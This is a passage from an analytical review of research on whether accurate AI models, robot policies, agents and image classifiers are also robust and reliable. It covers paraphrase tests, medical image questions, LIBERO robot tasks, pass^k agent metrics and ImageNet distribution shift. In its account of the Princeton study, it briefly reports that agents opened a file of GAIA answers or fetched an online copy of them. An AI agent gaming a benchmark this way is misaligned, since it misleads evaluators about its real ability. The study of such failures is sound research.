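| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, GSM8K | 95.9% | 91.0% | 72.8% | 97.7% |
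| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 95.9% | 91.5% | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, MATH-500 | 100% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 100% |

(The paper prints two sets of strict accuracies. The other set gives GPT-4.1 87.2% on GSM8K, but it also includes a model whose strict accuracy is higher than its average accuracy, which is impossible.)

On GSM8K, these models solved about 95% of the problems as originally worded but only 70 to 73% in every wording. This gap suggests that mastery doesn't bring robustness, but some of the paraphrases were probably faulty, and one faulty paraphrase is enough to keep a problem from counting as solved in every wording.

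Human annotators agreed that 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases they checked asked the same thing as the original, which leaves 7.6% in doubt. If all of those had changed the answer, a model that scores 94% would have lost about 7 points, more than any of the strong models did. With eight or so paraphrases per problem, the chance that a problem has at least one doubtful paraphrase is about

$$1 - 0.924^{8.4} \approx 49\%$$

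if the doubtful ones are spread at random. GPT-4.1 had mixed results on only about 27% of the problems. This is a worst case, because a paraphrase can fail a strict comparison of meaning and still have the same numerical answer. But it means that changed questions could account for much of the drop, and in principle all of it.

Faghih and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised human agreement to about 97.7%. They conclude that the stricter check didn't change their findings, which is true for weaker models. GPT-3.5's mark changed on 12.7% of the problems before the stricter check and 12.8% after it. But the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Much of the strongest models' slight instability may therefore have come from flawed paraphrases. The paper doesn't report the average drop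 under the stricter check, so it's unclear how much of the 4 to 6 points would remain.

The MATH-500 results raise a similar doubt. Qwen3-8B with reasoning solved all 137 problems on which it was scored, but it failed at least one paraphrase for eight of them. The published percentages imply that it failed some of the paraphrases for five of these problems and all of them for the other three. Those three problems account for most of its lost accuracy. Either their paraphrases left something out, or the model had memorized the original problems.

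The newest of the 13 models, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from spring 2025, so current models may be more stable. The experiment is good evidence that strong models sometimes fail a reworded version of a problem they can solve, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Medical questions and their images

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues name health care as a field where robustness matters as much as accuracy. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested leading models on medical multiple-choice questions that come with images, such as X-rays. GPT-5 scored 81% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 87% on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. The team, at Microsoft Research, then changed the NEJM questions in five ways. (They also ran the first test on the JAMA questions, where GPT-5 lost less than 4 points.)

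| Change | Does it preserve meaning? | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (743 questions) | No, information is missing | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Remove the image (175 questions that need it) | No, information is missing | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Reorder the options | Yes | 66.3% → 70.9% | 67.4% → 70.3% |
| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones | No, the question becomes easier | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% |
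| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | No, the right answer changes | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

Reordering the options is the only change that preserves meaning, and it did little harm to scores. Of the five models in that test, three scored 2 to 5 points higher, one barely changed and one, o4-mini, lost about 3 points. With 175 questions, chance could explain all of these differences. Gu and colleagues write that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but they report only average scores for this test, which don't show how many answers changed.

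Reordering did lower most scores when the image was missing. GPT-5's fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. But a model that can't see the image is mostly guessing, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect guesses to be unstable.

The other tests are better at revealing shortcuts, which are cues that let a model answer correctly without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Clinicians had picked the 175 questions because nobody should be able to answer them without the image, yet GPT-5 got 37.7% right from the text alone, well above the 20% expected from guessing. When Gu and colleagues also replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score fell to exactly 20%. The right answer was still on the list, so GPT-5's earlier success must have depended on the original wrong options. They may have helped it narrow down the diagnosis or recognise a published question.

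A lower score in these tests doesn't always mean worse behaviour. Without the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is probably what a doctor would want.

When the image changes so that a different option becomes correct, a robust system should change its answer. A model that ignored the new image would score perfectly on output consistency but give the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 32 points when Gu and colleagues changed the images in this way, although they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

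The study averages all five tests into one robustness score and suggests that newer models may be at least as brittle as older ones. Four of the five tests change the information or the difficulty, so the score is a poor guide to robustness under changes that preserve meaning. The models scored 66 to 87% on the unaltered questions, so the study also can't settle what happens after mastery.

### Robots and moved objects

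The robotics benchmark LIBERO is a better example of a nearly saturated benchmark. Developers often use it to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Its simulated tasks include picking up a named item and putting it in a basket. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lists recent LIBERO scores of 97 to 98.6%.

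These scores can collapse when the objects start in different places. In *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two models that had scored above 90%, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When the researchers removed the target object, the robot reached for the object's usual position and grasped at the air.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows results under four of these changes for three models with high original scores.

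| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% |

Some of these changes are large. For example, the camera could move to twice its usual distance. Still, models with similar scores on the original tasks responded very differently. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a camera on the robot's wrist scored 95.3% on the original tasks, less than 2 points below the standard version. When the main camera moved, it scored 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the standard version.

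Rewording the instructions lowered success relatively little, but OpenVLA-OFT's apparent robustness came largely from ignoring them. With no instruction at all, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

Two problems make these results hard to interpret. Moving an object may put it where no model could pick it up. Also, *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus's software adds stray text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 84.7% of its instructions. Removing this text improved two small models by up to 52 points but changed the other eight, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, by at most 8 points. The stray text therefore can't explain most of the collapse.

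To deal with the first problem, Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. They then compared five other models on these positions.

| Model | Standard positions | Moved positions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
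| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

The first three models are within a point of each other on the standard test and up to 67 points apart on the moved positions. Anyone choosing between X-VLA and π0.5 by their standard scores would have no idea of this difference. (The results also depend on how many movements the robot makes before it looks again. Here it was ten for every model. At π0.5's default of 50, that model scored 85.7% and 40.2%.)

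A single model can also lose robustness while its score stays perfect. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on individual tasks. On one task, its success rate from the standard positions was 100% both before and after this training, but its success rate from the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

Newer tests give similar results. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and misleading instructions. The models completed 79 to 97% of the undisturbed tasks and 40 to 63% of the disturbed ones. Models that did better on undisturbed tasks also tended to do better on disturbed ones, with a correlation of 0.85 (0.74 without the weakest model). However, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% on undisturbed tasks but 57% and 50%, respectively, on disturbed ones.

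Developers have made models somewhat more robust, but mostly to one kind of change at a time. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, which raised its score from 56% to 93% when the camera moved, but only from 22% to 30% when the starting pose changed. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that reaches 98% on LIBERO-Plus when the lighting changes, 70% when the camera moves and 66% when the arm starts in a different pose. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) makes a model much less sensitive to visual changes but does not fix its problems with reworded instructions and different starting poses. In these results, high scores do not seem to bring general robustness.

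Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim covers light changes to a prompt. Moving an object leaves the robot's goal the same but requires different movements, so it's closer to asking a new question than to rewording one. The robotics results therefore don't refute their claim, but they do undermine any general rule that a model with a near-perfect score will be robust.

### Did the models master the task or the test?

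Another reply, which has good evidence behind it, is that X-VLA never mastered picking up objects, only a test in which the object's starting position hardly varies. In six of the ten tasks that Ide and colleagues used, the object is in the same place in all 50 starting arrangements, and in the other four it moves by less than 2 centimetres. All of these places are within 5 millimetres of where the object stood in the training examples. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score by learning where to reach, without learning to find the object.

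Language models could have a similar advantage if, as Lunardi and colleagues suspected, their training data included some of the benchmark's questions (contamination). Faghih and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because rewording also helped models solve problems they had failed. By their percentages, when GPT-4.1 was marked on its majority result across the paraphrases of each GSM8K problem, it failed about 17 problems it had originally solved and solved about 13 it had originally failed. If it had simply memorised the originals, it should have lost far more problems than it gained. But average accuracy on GSM8K fell for every model, as it would if memory had helped a little with the original wording. Faulty paraphrases would also lower accuracy, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

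Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also argue that contamination is unlikely to explain consistent answers across 24 varied configurations, and they found no sign that models favoured any one of them. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised a particular prompt, but much weaker evidence that they hadn't memorised the questions, which were the same in all 24. A model that had memorised a review's label could give that label whatever instructions surrounded the review, so it might look more robust than it would be with reworded questions.

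### Can anyone recognise mastery without testing robustness?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues define a model's capability on a dataset as its average score. If mastery means a high score, the claim that mastery brings robustness can be tested, and X-VLA shows that it doesn't hold for every kind of task and change. One could defend the claim by saying that fragile models never mastered the task, but that would make the claim much less useful.

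If mastery instead means having the real skill, without shortcuts, X-VLA is no longer a counterexample. But its score of 97.8% didn't reveal that it lacked the skill. Ide and colleagues found that out only by moving the objects, which is a robustness test. If researchers treat every robustness failure as proof that the model hadn't mastered the task, no result can count against the claim that models are robust on tasks they have mastered. The claim also can't justify testing robustness less, because researchers would need those tests to know which models had mastered which tasks.

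To avoid this circularity, researchers need evidence of mastery that doesn't come from the robustness test itself. They could, for example, estimate separately how easy each question is for a model. Ishraq and colleagues based such an estimate on the expected length of the model's reasoning, but the method worked on one set of maths problems and gave the opposite result on another.

The variety of a benchmark's own questions is probably a better guide to whether a high score shows robustness. IMDB's reviews come from many people, who praise and complain in different ways. A model that labels 97% of them correctly has handled a lot of variation in language, so its score partly measures robustness. In the LIBERO tasks that Ide and colleagues used, the target's position barely varies, so a high score is no evidence of how a model would perform with the target elsewhere.

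This suggests a narrower claim that isn't circular. A high score should predict robustness to the kinds of variation the benchmark contains, but not to other kinds. Researchers could disprove this by, for instance, finding a model that scores well on a benchmark with widely varied object positions but fails when an object moves within that range.

GSM8K is a harder case even for this narrower claim. Its problems vary considerably in wording, and GPT-4.1 solved 94% of them. But for 26% of the problems it solved as originally worded, it solved some paraphrases and failed others. If faulty paraphrases caused most of those failures, the narrower claim still holds. If most were the model's own errors, even a high score on varied questions doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the same problem when it is reworded. To find out which, researchers would need to check by hand the paraphrases that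 the strongest models failed.

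## Does higher accuracy make AI agents more reliable?

Most of the unstable answers discussed so far have been wrong letters on a multiple-choice test. An AI agent can do more damage, because it acts through other programs and may refund the wrong customer or delete a file. A person who approves each action can catch a mistake before it takes effect, but nobody can do this when the agent works unattended.

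Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times, so passengers with identical cases could get different answers. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate could still help someone who checks its work, but shouldn't work unattended if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong.

### One success or success every time

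Researchers measure an agent's success over repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts at the same task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all $k$.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent. Over five attempts,

$$\text{pass@5} = 1 - 0.1^5 = 99.999\% \qquad \text{pass}^5 = 0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

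Over 20 attempts, pass^k falls to about 12%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) formally defines pass^k and uses the same rule for independent attempts at one task.

A benchmark score of 90% is an average over many tasks, so agents with that score can have a pass^20 anywhere from about 12% to 90%. The lowest value belongs to an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has the highest, and its pass@k and pass^k both stay at 90% however often it tries.

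Estimating pass^k from a few runs takes some care. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the observed success rate to the power $k$, which gives too high an answer on average. *WRIT* (2026) instead uses a formula from the creators of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of its $n$ runs on task $i$, the estimate over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

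This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The simpler method gives $0.8^3$, or 51%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k in the same way, by counting the sets with at least one success.

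A high pass@k is useful when someone can recognize the successful attempt, as a programmer can by running tests. It is less useful for an agent that works on a live database, because a failed first attempt may already have changed the records.

### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues published a preprint in February 2026 and a final version at the machine learning conference ICML that summer. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested agents built on these models on two benchmarks:

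- GAIA, the general assistant benchmark, with 165 questions that may require browsing the web, running code or reading files
- τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state

The study used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the remaining 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the corrected one.

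Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. It also attempted the tasks with five paraphrased instructions, with faults in its tools and with changed data formats. From these runs, Rabanser and colleagues calculated 12 measures, which they group into four dimensions:

- consistency, which covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts
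- robustness, which compares accuracy under paraphrases, faults and format changes with normal accuracy
- predictability, which compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success
- safety, which covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

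### A small rise in the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development improved reliability only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the newest models are much more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA.

Yet in the tracker's figures, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The correlation between the two is 0.92, but an extra 10 points of accuracy goes with only about 0.03 more reliability.

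Reliability rises less than accuracy partly because the reliability score starts high and has little room to rise. When both are measured by their shortfall from a perfect score, reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Between the least and most reliable agents, the share of failed tasks falls from 83% to 25%, a reduction of 70%, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a reduction of 58%.

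About three-quarters of the rise in reliability that accompanies higher accuracy comes from predictability. This is weaker evidence than it seems that more accurate agents are more reliable, because the predictability score depends directly on accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reported 80% confidence after every task would score 0.48 if it succeeded 20% of the time and 0.84 if it succeeded 80% of the time. Its score would rise even though nobody could use its confidence to tell which tasks had failed.

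When accuracy rises, some measures of reliability can improve much more than others. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Predictability rose by 0.15, robustness by 0.05 and consistency by 0.03.

### How often agents repeat a success

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

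This finding is partly due to how consistency is measured. Outcome consistency is high both for agents that nearly always succeed and for agents that nearly always fail. On GAIA, the weakest agent and one of the strongest both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

A user probably cares more about how likely an agent is to complete a task again after completing it once, which can be calculated from accuracy and outcome consistency. The table uses GAIA scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, with the models identified from its *Provider* page for Google and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

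| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success (calculated) | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.73 | 84% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.73 | 82% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.83 | 93% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% | 0.88 |
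| Weakest of the 15 agents | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% | 0.66 |

By this measure, the weakest agent is far less dependable than Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though their consistency scores are equal. Google's newer models are also clearly better than its older ones. So for these models, higher accuracy came with more dependable success.

The exception is GPT-5.5, which is 10 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less likely to repeat a success. Two of its runs on the same GAIA task have different outcomes about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On τ-bench, the figure for GPT-5.5 is only 11%, so it isn't equally inconsistent on every benchmark.

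### Faults, formats and paraphrases

Most agents lost little accuracy when faults occurred or formats changed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all 15 kept at least 91% when formats changed.

These tests were fairly mild. The testing software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but retried each failed call up to three times before returning a fault to the agent. The chance that all three retries failed was $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 10%, so the agent saw a fault in only about 2% of calls. An agent that made 10 calls would have an 81% chance of never seeing one. Format changes included writing a date differently or adding "please" and "thank you" to a question. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that real systems change in more ways.

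Paraphrasing the prompts reduced accuracy more. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, averaging 0.82, and the latest models generally did only modestly better. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

Accuracy poorly predicted prompt robustness across the 15 agents. The correlation between the two was about 0.4 on GAIA and only 0.1 when the scores were averaged over both benchmarks. With so few agents, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

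The paraphrases are a weak point. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so the test mixes rewording with noise. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information, but the only check the paper describes is the removal of very short versions. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Other paraphrases could just as easily have made questions harder.

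Agents handled paraphrases better on τ-bench than on GAIA, and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the limited choice of actions there. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer at each step. Scoring may also contribute, because GAIA requires agents to match a short answer, while τ-bench checks only the final state of the database.

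Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and task difficulty across GAIA's three difficulty levels, and suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's design or training. This is weak evidence against Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' argument that robustness depends on how hard a task is. Rabanser and colleagues note in a caption that prompt robustness is an exception, and it is the only one of their three measures that tests what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make claims about. Scores on the other two measures, which cover faults and formats, were so close to the maximum at every level that they could hardly have varied with difficulty.

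### How much weight the results can bear

τ-bench gives rough estimates because it has only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a margin of error of about 13 points when used to estimate its accuracy on similar tasks. GPT-5.5 has a perfect prompt robustness score and GPT-5.2 scores 0.87, but GPT-5.2's lower score corresponds to a loss of only about 8 points, or two tasks' worth of successes.

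Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent framework for each benchmark. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools, passes on its commands and handles errors. An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, points out that retries and fallbacks in this software are among the main ways developers make agents reliable. A different framework could therefore change the scores even with the same model.

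Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output. Reasoning models don't offer that option, so they ran with their providers' default settings. This difference may have made some newer models look less consistent than older ones. GAIA adds another source of variation, because web pages and search results can change between runs.

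The PREreview reviewer also objects to the equal weights, since a bank may care much more about some failures than others. Individual measures still have unequal weights, because the single measure of predictability makes up a third of the overall score, while outcome consistency and prompt robustness make up a ninth each. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 therefore ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, 0.79 to 0.78, although its outcomes are much less consistent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) draws on the Princeton measures but doesn't combine them, and advises setting a minimum for each result before testing.

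The mistake in the preprint's consistency formula lowered the scores by giving zero to every task with mixed outcomes. The original scores of 30 to 75% were therefore the percentage of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome, which is a meaningful measure but much stricter than the intended one. With the corrected formula, the scores on GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84.

While preparing the final version, Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that in many cases agents went straight to a copy online. Another error made the agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent. The researchers fixed these problems and report that the general trend remained the same.

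In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also list reasons why their interpretation might be wrong. One is that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend at the time continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. The researchers doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

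### Later tests with more runs

A larger experiment supports the claim that a model can score well on accuracy without succeeding consistently when it repeats a task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked whether each attempt had changed the right records and no others.

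| Model | Accuracy | Tasks completed in all 20 runs (pass^20) | Share of successes on those tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by 1 point in accuracy but 29 points in pass^20. With 507 tasks, the 29-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 is 8 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, but its pass^20 is almost the same.

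Pass^20 is a harsh standard because an agent with a 97% chance of completing a task would still fail at least once in 20 runs about 46% of the time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between runs. But the standard and the simulated customers were the same for every model, so neither is likely to explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.

A company that gave these tasks to GPT-6 Astra or Kimi-K3 would see about the same number of failures with either model. But GPT-6 Astra completes nearly half of the tasks every time, so the company could identify those tasks through testing and leave them to the agent. With Kimi-K3, it could do that for fewer than one task in five. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so its problem is mostly that it can't repeat its successes. Retrying until it succeeds would require a reliable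 way to check whether each run succeeded. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so an operator who looked only for error messages would miss them.

An agent's consistency can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which it divides into categories such as "go" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on the "stop" tasks. Even on the "go" tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% of tasks but all three times on only 31%.

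Both of these studies repeated the same tasks without rewording them. They support the findings about consistency, but not those about paraphrases or faults.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept this only for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same score can fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other on different tasks each time. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect that to continue for the foreseeable future because researchers keep creating harder benchmarks.

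The results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 strongly support the point about equal accuracy. The claim that the objection holds only as accuracy approaches 100% is too strong, because accuracy limits how unreliable an agent can be well before then.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Almost 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

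Many agents now have an accuracy of around 60% on difficult benchmarks, from which we can infer very little about whether they will succeed repeatedly on the same task. At 99.9%, there is hardly anything left to measure by repeating the same tasks. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues argue that unattended, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue.

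The prediction that benchmarks will keep getting harder also matters less to users than to researchers. A company that uses an agent only to change delivery addresses doesn't need it to do well on the newest benchmark. The agent might succeed 99.9% of the time on that one job much sooner. But showing this would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, far more than the 130 baseline runs that each agent made on τ-bench.

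The table also applies only if conditions stay the same. High accuracy on one version of a task doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on another. X-VLA, the robot model from the previous section, nearly always succeeded with the objects in their standard positions but usually failed once researchers moved them. More runs with the objects in their standard positions would not have revealed this.

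## Does competence protect against new data and deliberate attack?

Researchers in image recognition faced a similar question several years before the dispute over language models. Their main benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of photos that a program called a classifier has to sort into 1,000 categories. By 2019, developers had been tuning classifiers on the same test photos for almost ten years, and nobody knew whether the classifiers would score as well on new ones.

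In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking 10,000 new photos from Flickr and hiring online workers to check the labels. Every classifier did worse on the new photos. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much weaker one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

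The order of the classifiers hardly changed, though, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy (in percent) from the old one:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each extra point that classifiers scored on the old test photos went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If developers had only been fitting to the old photos, the latest classifiers should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest photos.

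They also concluded that robustness improves with accuracy, because the best classifier lost 10.7 points of accuracy and AlexNet lost 12.5. The relative increase in errors gives the opposite result. The best classifier's error rate rose by 63%, from 17.1% to 27.8%, while AlexNet's rose by 29%, from 43.5% to 56.0%. As with the ratios used for AI agents, the choice of measure can decide whether strong systems look more robust.

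### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's ordinary accuracy, measured on data like its training data, with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. For many kinds of new data, the models again fell close to a line when plotted on a probit scale. This scale stretches the distances near 0 and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%.

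| Task | New data | Models | Variation in new accuracy explained by ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 88.1% |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 53.6% |

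These results are some of the best evidence that robustness comes with competence. Each row compares models on a single pair of datasets, so the fit can't come from some datasets being harder than others, as it could in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' regression. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it only along the line.

The fit between original and new scores is less useful for choosing between the leaders. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested scored from 21% to 83% on the original photos, and a close fit is easier to get over such a wide range. The two best-known leaders were 0.4 points apart on the original photos but tied at 72.2% on the new ones.

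A tight line between original and new scores makes the drop in accuracy predictable, but only after somebody has collected and labeled new data to fit the line. Nobody could have worked out the 11-point loss on ImageNet from the original scores alone.

### Effective robustness

If stronger models do better on nearly everything, a high score on changed data may only show that a model is strong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed subtracting the score that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

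$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on changed data} - \text{predicted accuracy on changed data}$$

The prediction comes from a line fitted to standard models, which had no special training for robustness. Taori and colleagues give an example of two classifiers. One scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the changed one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. Recht and colleagues' line, used here as an illustration, gives these results:

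| | Original | Changed | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Classifier B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

B is still slightly better on the changed photos, so someone who only wanted the most correct labels would choose it. But A has something that ordinary accuracy doesn't account for, and a developer might want to identify it and add it to B.

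Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Most methods for making classifiers more robust did not raise accuracy on unedited photos from a different source beyond what accuracy on the original test predicted. Robustness to artificial changes, such as blur or added noise, was at best a weak predictor of robustness on those photos. Similarly, tests that add typos to prompts may not measure how well a model handles the changes that users actually make.

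The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were usually small. On photos from a different source, the standouts among the most accurate classifiers had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points. The one with 1.1 points, which was trained on 300 million extra images, reached 2.4 and 7.4 points on two tests of small changes between video frames. But more data didn't always help, as another classifier trained on the same images scored −0.2 points on photos from a different source.

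Effective robustness can mislead when reported without the raw scores, because a model can gain it by getting worse on the original test. Classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between video frames. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a method raises or lowers accuracy on the changed data, which they call relative robustness, and look for methods that improve both measures.

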